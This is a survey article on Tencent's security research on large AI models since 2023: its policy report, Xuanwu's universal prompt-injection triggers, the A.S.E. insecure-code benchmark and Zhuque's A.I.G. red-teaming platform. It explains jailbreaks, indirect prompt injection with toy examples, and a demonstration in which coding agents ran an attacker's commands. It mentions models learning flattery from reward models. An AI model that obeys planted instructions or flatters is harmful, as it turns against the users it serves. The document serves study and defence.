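# Tencent's red-teaming research and security reports on large AI models since 2023

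## The labs, the documents and the terms

Tencent, the Shenzhen company that runs the messaging app WeChat, develops large AI models under the name Hunyuan and has several research teams that look for security flaws in software. Since 2023, two of those teams, Xuanwu Lab and Zhuque Lab, and the company's policy institute, Tencent Research Institute, have published reports, papers, tools and test results on the security of large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for systems like those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Much of this work is red-teaming, or attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before others do. The documents range from a policy report on ethics to a count of how often planted instructions misled an AI agent, and "security" covers different risks in different documents.

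### The labs and the institute

Xuanwu is the older lab. It was founded in 2014 as Tencent's first security research laboratory, according to Tencent Security's website, as cited in *From Vegas to Chengdu*, Benincasa's (2024) study of Chinese hacking teams for ETH Zürich. Xuanwu belongs to a joint laboratory that Tencent set up in Shenzhen in 2016 as the research division of Tencent Security. The number of labs in the division is unclear. Benincasa found two lists of seven on Tencent's website, with only four names in common, and estimated "between 7 and 10". One is Tencent Keen Security Lab, formed in January 2016 from a team that had won prizes for breaking into browsers and phones.

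Tencent Xuanwu Lab has traditionally looked for flaws in other companies' products. Between 2017 and 2020, by Benincasa's count, it sent Microsoft and Apple more reports of zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about) than any other Tencent team. The older entries on the lab's website describe similar work, including a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader (2019), a way to make fast chargers put out a destructive voltage (2020) and weak privacy apps on Android phones (2021). Large models first appear there in December 2023. A month later, two of the lab's researchers, Guannan Wang and Guancheng Li, wrote that Xuanwu had been studying uses of AI in security since before the release of ChatGPT.

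Zhuque Lab works more directly on AI. Tencent founded it in 2019 under the Security Platform Department, which already had a research team called Blade; Huanqiu (2018) reported that two Blade researchers had spoken at a security conference in Vancouver. Zhuque Lab says it studies attack and defence in AI security, and lists four fields: the security of language models, the security of AI agents, the use of AI in security work, and the detection of AI-generated content. Its best-known product is A.I.G. (AI-Infra-Guard), an open-source platform for red-teaming AI systems. The lab has also written a textbook, *AI Security: Technology and Practice*, and drawn up what it calls the world's first systematic matrix of threats to AI systems. It says it has helped NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and several open-source projects fix serious flaws, and that they have publicly thanked it.

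Both labs use the phrase "AI security" for two quite different activities: protecting AI systems from attack, and using AI to attack or defend ordinary software. Some of their most striking numbers come from the second. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* reports that the lab's bug-hunting system solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks in a security benchmark, or 84.0%, against 68.7% for the same underlying model in a different setup. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Vghost* concerns a Linux bug that the lab's own AI system found. Xuanwu's alert-sorting model of January 2024 also belongs in this second group. These results are evidence about how useful models are to security teams, but provide little evidence about how well anyone can defend the models themselves.

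Tencent Research Institute, which does policy work, is the lead author of the company's main policy statement on large-model safety and ethics, a report whose English title is usually some version of *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024*. ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, covered the report in *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). It lists the co-authors as a school at Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University, Tencent's Hunyuan team and Zhuque Lab. The Hunyuan team builds Tencent's models, and Zhuque Lab's work includes attacking models to test them.

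### Four kinds of document

A policy report sorts risks into categories and argues for measures by companies or governments. It is good evidence of its authors' views, but it cannot show how often an attack works unless it cites someone else's measurement. Nobody outside the author group has to approve it before publication, and the 2024 report's authors included a developer with a commercial interest in how readers see large models.

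An academic paper is narrower in scope. It describes a method and reports the results of testing it on named models, ideally in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. Zhuque Lab says it has published at ICLR, CVPR, NeurIPS and ACL, research conferences where other specialists review each submission. It also lists Black Hat and DEF CON, where security professionals choose the talks and care a good deal about whether an attack is new and works on real products. A preprint, which researchers post online themselves, has not been peer reviewed unless a conference or journal later accepts it. Even peer-reviewed results cover only the model versions tested, which the developer may have replaced by the time the paper appears.

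A tool with a technical report is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can read and run its open-source code and see exactly which weaknesses it looks for. A clean scan does not prove that a system is secure, since the scanner can only find the weaknesses it was built to detect. Zhuque Lab points out that Black Hat selected A.I.G. for Arsenal, its programme of tool demonstrations, and that DeepSeek officially recommends it. These are reasons to take the tool seriously, but neither is an outside audit of how many flaws it catches or misses.

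A published test applies such a tool to a particular product and reports a number, usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test items, that a judge counts as successful. The two denominators can give very different figures for the same experiment. The judge is often another language model, called a judge model, which also makes mistakes. Zhuque Lab's test of the agent software DeepSeek Harness consisted of 14,560 runs. With a sample that large, chance has little effect on the overall rate, but the rate still depends on which attacks were used, and the lab both chose the attacks and built the testing platform. Any review of such a test comes after publication, if an outsider has the materials to repeat it and does so.

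The kinds overlap. Xuanwu's white paper on AI web crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages for AI services, combines tests of several commercial products with an open-source protection tool. The table labels each document by its main contribution. It covers work on the security of AI systems that is documented on the lab's own pages or in a reliable outside source. It leaves out the use of AI to find bugs and notices about single bugs, such as Xuanwu's January 2026 warning about an add-on to the image-generation tool ComfyUI.

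| Date | Document | Authors and partners | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Scheme for hiding private details in prompts, run on the user's own device | Yu Chen, Tencent Xuanwu Lab | Research article |
| By 30 January 2024 | *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* | Tencent Research Institute, with Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, the Hunyuan team and Zhuque Lab, according to ChinAI | Policy report |
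| August 2025 | Universal triggers for prompt injection, presented at Black Hat | Jiashuo Liang and Guancheng Li, Tencent Xuanwu Lab | Conference research |
| February 2026 | *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* | Guancheng Li and Zheng Wang, Tencent Xuanwu Lab | Tool with technical report |
| February 2026 | *Ghost Dependencies*, on supply-chain risks from AI coding agents | Tianchu Chen, Tencent Xuanwu Lab | Published test |
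| 2026 | Scan of over 50,000 agent skills on the site ClawHub | Tencent Zhuque Lab | Published test |
| August 2026 | Prompt-injection test of DeepSeek Harness | Tencent Zhuque Lab | Published test |
| No date on the lab's page | SkillTrustBench, a benchmark for the safety of agent skills | Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, with Tencent Zhuque Lab | Benchmark |
| No date on the lab's page | A.I.G. (AI-Infra-Guard) | Tencent Zhuque Lab | Tool |

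The month given for the 2024 report is inferred from coverage of it. *Tencent Report* (Anderson, 2024), a short news item dated 30 January, described the report as recent, and Ding's newsletter discussed it on 5 February.

The first of the dated rows deals with what users type into a chatbot, and the second with large models in general. From August 2025 onwards, every row concerns agents or the software around them. Xuanwu explained the shift in its Black Hat article, saying that models were turning from conversation partners into systems that write code, operate browsers and run commands, and that the same trick does more damage when the targeted model can act.

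### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists tend to distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns harm that a system causes through its own behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, while security concerns people who set out to break, steal or misuse the system. Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both, so translators have to choose between the two English terms.

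Ding's newsletter shows that the choice between "security" and "safety" is unsettled. In the issue of 5 February 2024, the headline calls the Tencent institute's publication the "Large Model Security & Ethics Report", but the list of links translates the same Chinese title as "Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024". A week later, in *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics* (2024), Ding used "Security" in both places. For a later report by the research institute CAICT, he wrote "Safety/Security".

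None of these is a mistranslation, but the Chinese term can cover both hackers and stolen data, which an English reader may expect from "security", and a badly behaved model, which they may expect from "safety". The word in a title is therefore a poor guide to a document's scope, and readers have to look at the risks it lists. Tencent's *Responsible AI Principles* uses both words in its English text, which refers to anchoring technical progress in "AI safety and security".

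### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents

Alignment is training that makes a language model's behaviour fit intended values and rules, which includes teaching it to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce the forbidden content anyway. For example, a chatbot trained never to give away the endings of detective novels might refuse to name the murderer, but reveal the name when a user asks it to play a librarian who keeps no secrets. Many developers also add a guardrail, a separate filter, often a smaller model, that checks inputs or outputs. In this example, it would catch the murderer's name before it reached the user.

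Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in material that the model has to process, such as a web page or a file. For example, the author of a recipe page might hide a line telling any AI that reads it to praise cats, and an assistant asked to summarise the recipe would then add a paragraph praising cats. This is hard to prevent because the model receives the user's request and the recipe as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which part has authority. In a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is normally the victim and may never see the planted instruction.

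An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write. If you ask an agent to arrange dinner for four on Friday, it can check your calendar, search for restaurants and make a booking. Developers often connect the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. They can also add agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Tools and skills give an attacker more places to put malicious text, and that text can do more harm because the agent can act on it. For example, a hidden line on a restaurant's page could make the agent book a table for the wrong number of people.

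### TC260 and CAICT

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts national standards under the Standardization Administration of China. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is guidance without legal force. Its February 2024 requirements for generative AI services became the basis of a draft national standard, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under Chinese law, a national standard is binding only if the state classes it as mandatory.

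The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's industry ministry. Its reports are not binding, and *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), on managing AI risk, offers companies advice on practice. But the reports have close ties to government. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's 2025 report has four authors, whose affiliations include the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

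## The 2024 safety and ethics report with Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities

Tencent and its partners released the *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* (大模型安全与伦理研究报告2024), whose subtitle refers to leading large-model innovation through responsible AI, at the end of January 2024. Tencent had unveiled its own model, Hunyuan, in September 2023, claiming that it could beat ChatGPT on some benchmarks, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. That same month, Tencent adopted an AI Data Security Management Policy, which sets principles for handling data in AI work.

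ChinAI (2024) does not name the Tsinghua school or the Zhejiang laboratory when it credits the authors. It is also unclear which partner wrote which part, so the universities' names on the report do not guarantee that anyone outside Tencent checked what the company wrote about itself.

### Protecting the code and the service

Anderson's two-minute summary of the report gives subjects and recommendations but no evidence. In the part on model security, Tencent first stresses protecting the source code of large models, the company's other assets, the development cycle and the environments in which engineers work, particularly as a model moves from development to deployment. An attacker with one engineer's login may be able to copy the code, or change a line that the company then ships to every user, and alignment training does not prevent either.

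The report recommends that developers strengthen the client side, the link layer, the service layer and the infrastructure before launch. In ordinary usage, these layers follow the path of a user's question. The client is the app or web page where the user types it, and the link is the network connection that carries it. The service layer is the software that receives the question, checks who sent it and passes it to the model. The infrastructure is the machines, storage and networks that all of this runs on. A flaw in any layer can expose a conversation even if the model itself works perfectly.

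The advice for after launch covers whatever an outsider can reach: web pages, interfaces, apps and mini-programs. Mini-programs are small apps that run inside a bigger one, such as WeChat. Their inclusion weakly suggests that the advice was written with Tencent's own products in mind, though Alibaba and Baidu have mini-programs too.

Nearly all of this advice would also suit an online bank. It is still sound advice for a chatbot, which runs on ordinary servers and can leak customer data in ordinary ways. But "large-model security" in this report includes a good deal of conventional computer security, and a company could follow all of the advice in this part and still have a model that anyone could talk into misbehaving.

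### A borrowed list of ten risks

For risks more specific to language models, the report drew on work from abroad. Ding later recalled in *ChinAI* that it highlighted a list of ten critical vulnerabilities from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. He had linked to the list when he covered the report in *ChinAI #254* (Ding, 2024).

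The ten names below come from CloudInsight's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Complete Guide*. The guide labels them as the 2025 version, but they match the 2023/24 edition, which was current when Tencent's report came out.

| OWASP's name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| Insecure output handling | Other software accepts the model's output without checking it, and may even run it as code |
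| Training data poisoning | Someone tampers with the data from which the model learns |
| Model denial of service | Heavy requests use up computing power, so the service slows down or becomes very expensive to run |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A flawed or malicious component, dataset or ready-made model gets into the system |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals private or confidential data in an answer |
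| Insecure plugin design | An add-on acts on what the model sends it without proper checks |
| Excessive agency | The system has more powers than its job requires, so a mistake or an attack does more damage |
| Overreliance | People trust output that is wrong |
| Model theft | Someone copies a model that its owner meant to keep private |

Several of these correspond to concerns Anderson mentions. Guarding the source code and development environment helps protect against supply-chain flaws and model theft. Anderson also lists data security, privacy breaches and resistance to attack as "real challenges" in applying large models. These overlap with sensitive information disclosure and prompt injection.

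Most of the ten risks involve an attacker, but overreliance occurs whenever a user believes a confident wrong answer. An English-speaking specialist might well call it a safety problem. Excessive agency can also cause harm without an attacker, since an assistant with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones by accident. Excessive agency and insecure plugin design are both risks of connecting models to tools, and they were already on a list Tencent was using in January 2024, well before its labs published most of their work on agents.

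The list is a sensible starting point for a developer who wants to know what to look for, but it goes out of date. OWASP's website now has separate editions for 2023/24, 2025 and 2026, the last posted on 3 August 2026.

### Value alignment

The report also discusses value alignment at some length, a subject with no entry of its own among OWASP's ten. In Anderson's summary, value alignment covers human preferences and intentions as well as values and ethical principles. The report describes it as essential for trust and safety when people work with AI, and outlines four approaches that companies and researchers were exploring.

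The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a given answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This made chatbots far more pleasant to use, but the reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and the language model learns to flatter if the people choosing tend to prefer flattery.

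Scalable supervision, which English-speaking researchers usually call scalable oversight, addresses the related problem that people can't reliably check work that is too long or difficult for them. For example, a reviewer who can't find the bug in a large program might ask another model to point out suspicious lines and then judge those. This works only if the second model is honest and competent enough to help.

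Developers can intervene earlier by removing, rewriting or adding training data before the model learns from it. This can reduce unwanted behaviour, but a filter strict enough to remove every dangerous passage may also remove legitimate material such as chemistry lessons.

In the fourth approach, explainable AI, researchers try to find out why a model gave a particular answer. An explanation may show that the model reached a good answer for a bad reason, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Tencent was interested in this before the chatbot boom, and published its first Explainable AI Report in 2022, according to IMD.

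All four were established lines of research in the field. Anderson reports no Tencent experiments with them on Hunyuan, and this part of his summary reads like a survey of other people's work.

The report seems to treat alignment as a third subject, closely related to security and ethics. The best evidence is Anderson's summary, which lists "AI safety, ethics, and human-machine alignment" as matters for governments, industry and academia to work on. However, the wording is Anderson's English and may not follow the report's own chapter divisions. Ding evidently thought alignment important, because he put value alignment in the headline of his second issue on the report.

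It is useful to keep alignment separate from the protection of code and servers because a model can be badly aligned even on a perfectly secure machine with no attacker. The two subjects overlap in jailbreaks, which are attacks on alignment itself. Zhuque Lab later built tests to measure how well models resist them.

Tencent soon made a commercial argument for alignment as well. *2024大模型十大趋势*, a July 2024 survey of ten trends in large models, lists human-machine alignment as the tenth. The contents page describes it as an important source of competitive strength for large-model products and says it matters for the future of artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. The survey's editorial board included Si Xiao, the head of Tencent Research Institute, and Ma Lizhuang, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The survey is a forecast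 about technology and markets, with chapters on computing power, games and humanoid robots, so it hardly counts as a second joint security report. Still, when customers want a model to do what they ask, a company has a reason besides ethics to pay for alignment.

### What Tencent documented and what it recommended

Anderson's summary contains no test design, sample size or attack success rate. It includes a call for models that are robust against adversarial tactics, but no example of a model that met or failed such a standard. On this evidence, the report shows what Tencent and its partners thought developers should do, but not how far Tencent was already doing it.

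The difference matters most for the advice on code and servers, because a company can easily produce evidence there. If Tencent's security staff had attacked Hunyuan's service before launch, for example, they could have counted the flaws they found, graded them by severity and recorded how long the engineers took to fix them. These numbers would let readers judge whether strengthening the four layers had worked. Companies are understandably reluctant to publish them, since a list of past flaws can help an attacker find the next one, but totals without technical details would reveal little.

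Some evidence of Tencent's practice comes from outside the report. In its data security policy of September 2023, which predates the report, Tencent imposed a rule on itself. This is more than a recommendation, but it does not show that staff follow the policy. In its *Responsible AI Principles*, Tencent now describes its internal governance as robust, though this is the company's own assessment.

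For the future, the report suggests modelling the overall safety risks of AI, building safety evaluation systematically, making models more transparent and easier to explain, and sharing good practice among companies. The evaluation proposal is the easiest to check, since outsiders can see whether a benchmark exists and is still updated. Later experience in China suggests that benchmarks are hard to maintain. When Ding checked three important Chinese safety benchmarks, he found that only CAICT's seemed to receive regular updates, and its first update of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

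### How readers received it

Anderson called the report a substantial contribution to AI governance and a roadmap for further work, but he did not test any of its claims.

Ding's later passing comment in ChinAI is more informative. While translating CAICT's 2025 report on AI risk, he noticed the same OWASP list that he remembered from Tencent's report, and he took this as one example of how closely Chinese scholars and policymakers follow AI governance abroad. The dates give his view some support. Tencent's report used the list more than three months before the date of OWASP's own Chinese translation of release 1.1, *LLM Top 10 for LLMs 2024* (2024), which is dated 7 May 2024.

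Ding's comment is about the sources cited, and it leaves open whether the report used the list of ten vulnerabilities well. Testing a model for all ten takes months, far longer than citing them, and Ding does not say that the report includes such tests.

### Related reports from companies and universities

Tencent was one of several Chinese companies credited on reports of this kind, and its combination of hacking, data and ethics was not unusual at the time. In December 2023, a month before Tencent's report, CAICT and the AI company SenseTime published a study of trustworthy large models. They had begun work in September and interviewed providers and business users of the technology. The main contributors were Ant Group, Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, but not Tencent. Its preface lists security flaws, privacy leaks, vulnerability to attack, bias and discrimination, and infringement and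 misuse.

Fudan University released a report on AI with a companion volume, *Reassurance and Empowerment*, that develops Tencent Research Institute's slogan "reassure the public and empower humanity" into an academic argument. *Reassurance and Empowerment* argues that the two aims are in tension and do not carry equal weight. The main report proposes an AI system with a component for perceiving values, another for resolving conflicts between them and a loop for correcting its own mistakes, which is close to value alignment. Fudan credits the institute with the slogan, but that does not make Tencent a co-author, and the companion volume is a work of ethics rather than a security evaluation.

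## Research papers from Xuanwu and Zhuque labs

Tencent Xuanwu Lab's website lists one method of attacking language models since 2023, a form of prompt injection, and has no entry on jailbreaks in that period. Three of the lab's researchers described the prompt injection method in a November 2024 paper, and two of them presented it at Black Hat in August 2025.

Zhuque's record is harder to establish because Tencent Zhuque Lab names six conferences on its website but gives no titles, authors or years for its work there. The claim is plausible, and *Securing the AI Agent*, the A.I.G. technical report (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists ten authors whose names could be checked against the proceedings. A paper found this way might not concern jailbreaks, since the lab also works on detecting AI-generated images, a natural subject for the computer vision conference CVPR.

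### Universal triggers for prompt injection

In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, Liang, Li and Yu (2024) address a practical problem for attackers. They note that an experienced attacker usually needs several attempts to gain full control over a model's output, and that success depends heavily on the surrounding text. For example, a planted line that works when an assistant summarises a web page may fail when the assistant translates the same page. All three work at Xuanwu, which Yang Yu heads.

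They looked for a trigger, a piece of text that removes this dependence. "Universal" means that the trigger works for any output the attacker wants, and "context-independent" means that it works whatever text surrounds it. The third property in the title, precise control, matters most for agents, because a command with one wrong character may not run at all, while a chatbot misleads its user even if it produces only roughly the sentence the attacker wanted.

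An attacker needs a copy of the model to compute such a trigger. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker calculates which small changes to the input would push the model towards the desired output, and keeps those that help. The result is a short sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, which may be meaningless to a person.

The calculation requires a copy of the model, which developers of closed models don't release, so the method applies most directly to models that anyone can download. Each trigger is also specific to one model, so an attacker has to search again for each new model. But the search is the difficult part, and a much less skilled attacker can use a trigger that somebody else has found.

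Promptfoo's *Universal LLM Output Control* (2024), an entry in a database of weaknesses in language models, lists ten affected models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and five from Meta's Llama family. They range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the problem was not confined to very small models. Conference Intel's *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, an apparently machine-written summary of the Black Hat talk, adds a small DeepSeek model and gives a success rate of roughly 70%, presumably of attempts, across varied prompts and target outputs. This second-hand figure suggests that the attack often works, but it is not good enough to rank models or compare the method with others.

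At Black Hat, the researchers targeted coding agents. According to Conference Intel, they were able, without knowing the developer's instructions to the model, to get agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. Those instructions are often secret, and an attack that has to be tailored to them is harder to reuse. However, the models on Promptfoo's list all date from 2024, and the demonstration is little evidence of how often the same attack would work on a current agent that has a guardrail and needs the user's approval for each command.

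### Xuanwu's other work on language models

Most of Xuanwu's publications on protecting language-model systems concern what surrounds the model. The earliest example is Yu Chen's prompt-privacy scheme of December 2023. People paste names, addresses and medical details into chatbots, and the service provider receives all of it, even if no attacker tricks the model. The scheme hides these details on the user's device before the prompt is sent, and can restore them afterwards. Tencent Xuanwu Lab calls it the first scheme of its kind that can run on a user's device, and describes it as lighter than secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods for computing on data that no single party can see in full.

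The 2026 white paper on AI web crawlers concerns the browser that an AI service runs in its own data centre to read pages for its users. This browser poses a wider risk than one on a laptop because it sits close to a company's internal systems, and an attacker can choose what it reads by putting up a web page. The attack targets the browser, so it can succeed even if the model ignores every planted instruction. After testing several large AI products, Guancheng Li and Zheng Wang concluded that the usual protection, timely updates plus a sandbox that confines the browser, isn't enough. They recommend switching off browser features that the service doesn't need and isolating the browser while it runs.

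In *Ghost Dependencies*, also from 2026, Tianchu Chen tested popular coding agents and found that they make unsafe choices on the user's behalf, particularly about the software supply chain, meaning the outside components used to build a program. Tencent Xuanwu Lab describes the effects as persistent and covert, and a programmer may never learn that the agent picked an unfamiliar component they would have checked.

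Xuanwu has also continued to use models to find flaws in ordinary software. In August 2025, its bug-hunting system, Atuin, found a flaw in the gnark library that scored 8.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Gnark is used for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

### A.S.E. and insecure code

A coding assistant can also create a security problem without being attacked, by writing insecure code. Tencent's main study of this risk is *A.S.E* (AI Code Generation Security Evaluation). The company's Wukong Code Security Team, not Xuanwu or Zhuque, produced it with five university groups, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software. Wukong is part of Tencent's Security Platform Department, which also houses Zhuque. *A.S.E* was first posted in August 2025 (Lian, Wang and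 colleagues, 2025), and a peer-reviewed version appeared in the *Findings* volume of ACL 2026 (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Earlier tests of code security mostly asked models for short, self-contained snippets. Real programmers work inside large projects, where the safety of a line may depend on code in another file. Lian and colleagues therefore built their test from real projects with known security flaws. They started with more than 100,000 entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of such flaws, and kept web-related ones that had a traceable fix and came from popular or still active projects. They then ran static analysis tools, which look for dangerous patterns in code without running it, and kept the cases where the alerts matched the lines changed in the fix. This left 199 candidates, which they reviewed by hand and cut to 40. They also made 80 variants by renaming variables and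 rearranging code, so that a model could not succeed by remembering the original. The final test has 120 tasks.

In each task, the model receives a file with the flawed passage cut out, a description of what the missing code should do and related files from the same project. It must write the missing passage as a patch that software can insert automatically. Half the tasks are in PHP, a language common on websites, and only 2.5% are in Java. They cover four kinds of flaw, of which SQL injection is the most common. A typical case is a website's search box whose code pastes a visitor's words straight into a database command, so that the database may treat some of those words as part of the command. Programmers have long prevented this by sending the command and the words separately.

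On one such task, Qwen3-235B-Instruct kept the two separate, while DeepSeek-V3 joined them as the original programmer had. Claude Sonnet 4, in its slower "thinking" mode, produced a patch that took the right approach but targeted the wrong lines, so the software could not insert it.

The benchmark has three scores. Quality is the share of runs in which the patch can be applied and passes basic checks such as correct syntax. Security is the share in which the number of alerts for the flaw falls. Stability measures how much a model's results vary over three runs of a task. The overall score is 0.6 × security + 0.3 × quality + 0.1 × stability.

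Lian and colleagues tested 26 models, all from July 2025 or earlier, and none reached 50 on security. The last column below shows the security score divided by the quality score, a rough estimate of how often a model's usable code was also secure.

| Model | Security | Quality | Secure share of usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 48.03 | 82.08 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.72 | 91.58 | 51% |
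| GPT-4o | 45.65 | 72.46 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.89 | 85.87 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.78 | 92.37 | 38% |
| Hunyuan-T1 | 15.57 | 20.21 | 77% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first overall, with a total of 63.01 under the paper's formula. The introduction gives the total as 52.79, which is evidently wrong. The version that Lian and colleagues published at ACL has the same mismatch.

Tencent's own model, Hunyuan-T1, finished 21st. It mostly failed to produce usable patches, which lowered its security score as well as its quality score, because a patch that can't be applied can't reduce the number of alerts and scores zero on both. When it did produce a usable patch, the code was usually secure, although a model that completes only the easier tasks will look good on that measure. OpenAI's o3 is the extreme case. It failed almost every time, so it scored 0.36 on both security and quality but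 98.91 on stability.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote usable code more often than any other model, but most of that code still contained the flaw. For a company choosing a coding assistant, this is arguably worse than a patch that fails to apply, because a programmer notices a failed patch immediately but may never notice a vulnerability in working code.

Larger models didn't reliably write more secure code. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 65.08 on quality against 52.95 for the 7-billion version, but its security score was almost ten points lower. In the newer Qwen3 series, security scores rose with size among the ordinary models, from 32.08 to 48.03, but fell among the "thinking" ones, from 33.57 to 24.51. The paper also reports that "thinking" modes do worse on security than faster ones, but the evidence for this is weak for the Claude models. The gap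 between the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about two points, which could easily be chance with only 120 tasks, many of them variants of one another. Claude Sonnet 4 lost less than a point on security when it was thinking, but more than 15 on quality.

These scores don't measure how often AI writes insecure code in everyday work. Each task comes from a place where a human programmer made a mistake, which makes it harder than average, and there is no human score for comparison. The static tools don't run the code, so a patch that avoids the flaw by failing to do its job could still count as secure. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot verify whether the code works and that it misses flaws that appear only when a program runs.

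Version 2.0 of the benchmark, described on Ecosyste.ms, partly fixes this. It adds tests that run the code, covers 29 types of flaw instead of four, and can evaluate whole coding agents such as Claude Code as well as models on their own.

Of the ten risks that the 2024 joint report took from OWASP, overreliance is the closest match for insecure code. Jailbreak and prompt-injection tests would not detect the problem, because the user makes an ordinary request and no attacker is involved until the website is live.

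### University partners and disclosure

Universities supplied much of the labour for A.S.E. Only four of its 22 authors list Tencent as their affiliation. Ten students with experience of finding and fixing web flaws, five of them doctoral candidates, built the tasks. The work takes skill and is hard to automate, because someone has to trace how a visitor's input travels through an unfamiliar project and write a rule that catches the specific flaw. Tencent and Peking University share first and corresponding authorship, so the academics appear to be full partners.

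Xuanwu works with universities mostly on conventional security. Two groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University helped it reproduce the gnark flaw, and a Tsinghua team worked with it on hijacking connections over encrypted mobile and Wi-Fi networks. The trigger paper has no university author.

Flaws in ordinary software can be reported to the developer and patched before they are made public. Xuanwu reported a flaw in a ComfyUI add-on that let an attacker break in remotely without an account, and the add-on's developers fixed it before the lab published its warning in January 2026. Tencent Zhuque Lab says it has helped open-source projects including Linux, Hugging Face and OpenClaw in the same way. A.S.E. required no new disclosure because its tasks come from flaws that already had a public record and a fix.

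The universal triggers are harder to fix. In its summary of the Black Hat research, Tencent Xuanwu Lab warns that an attacker could take over a user's computer, but it doesn't mention a fix or any report to Alibaba or Meta. Even if the lab did tell them, neither company can recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The companies can train their next versions to resist known triggers, but an attacker can then search for new ones. The makers of coding agents are better placed to limit the damage, for instance by restricting which commands an agent may run without asking.

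## Zhuque Lab's four-layer model of AI agent security

Limits on an agent's commands work best when its owner knows what an attacker could make the agent do. Zhuque Lab's tool for testing this is A.I.G. The June 2026 technical report on the platform, by Yang and colleagues, is the lab's fullest account of where AI agents fail and what a tester needs to prove it.

### From three checks to four layers

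A.I.G. was much narrower in September 2025, when Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* presented it as a platform with three checks. It attacked models with jailbreaks, searched the software around them for known flaws, and audited MCP servers, the programs that give an agent tools, for nine categories of risk. The lab described the jailbreak check as the core function. None of the three tested how a finished agent behaves in conversation or covered agent skills.

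According to the release notes on Tencent's project page, *A.I.G*, the lab added the conversation test to the platform on 10 March 2026, along with a security check for the open-source agent OpenClaw. By June the platform also scanned skills. Yong Yang, who heads Tencent's Security Platform Department and started the project, had shifted its focus from infrastructure flaws towards agents that misuse tools or exceed their permissions.

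Tencent Zhuque Lab describes its earlier AI Threat Matrix as a map of threats and attack paths from the attacker's point of view, which helps a defender list what might go wrong. The June report instead starts with how a tester would prove that a particular flaw exists. It also puts the agent at the centre and treats the model as one of four layers. In Zhuque's view, AI security had grown from the model, its servers and its tools to include the skills an agent installs and what the agent does on a user's behalf.

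### Four kinds of evidence

| Layer | Example of a flaw | Evidence needed | A.I.G.'s method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that anyone can use without logging in | Signature: a recognisable trace, such as a version number or an exposed file | Fixed rules |
| Protocol and tools | A tool that runs any text it receives as a command | Semantic: an understanding of what code or a description does | A language model audits the code or description |
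| Agent behaviour | A customer-service agent that reveals its secret instructions | Behavioural: what the agent does when someone talks to it | A language model plays a hostile user |
| Model | A model that answers a forbidden question when the user disguises it | Statistical: a success rate over many attempts | Many jailbreak attempts, scored by a judge model |

Yang and colleagues infer from this that each layer should be tested with the cheapest method that can produce the evidence it requires. A fixed rule can recognise an outdated model server quickly and consistently. A language model could too, but it would be slower, more expensive and less consistent. However, no fixed rule can predict whether a customer-service agent will reveal its instructions. The lab concludes that no scanner with a single method can cover a whole AI system.

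Outside evidence supports at least one of these pairings. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared six scanners that look for malicious agent skills. (The first author is Kang Yang of the University of Utah, not Tencent's Yong Yang.) On a dataset of attacks written in plain language instead of code, two of the scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills using fixed rules alone, and 96.8% and 64.5% with a language model added.

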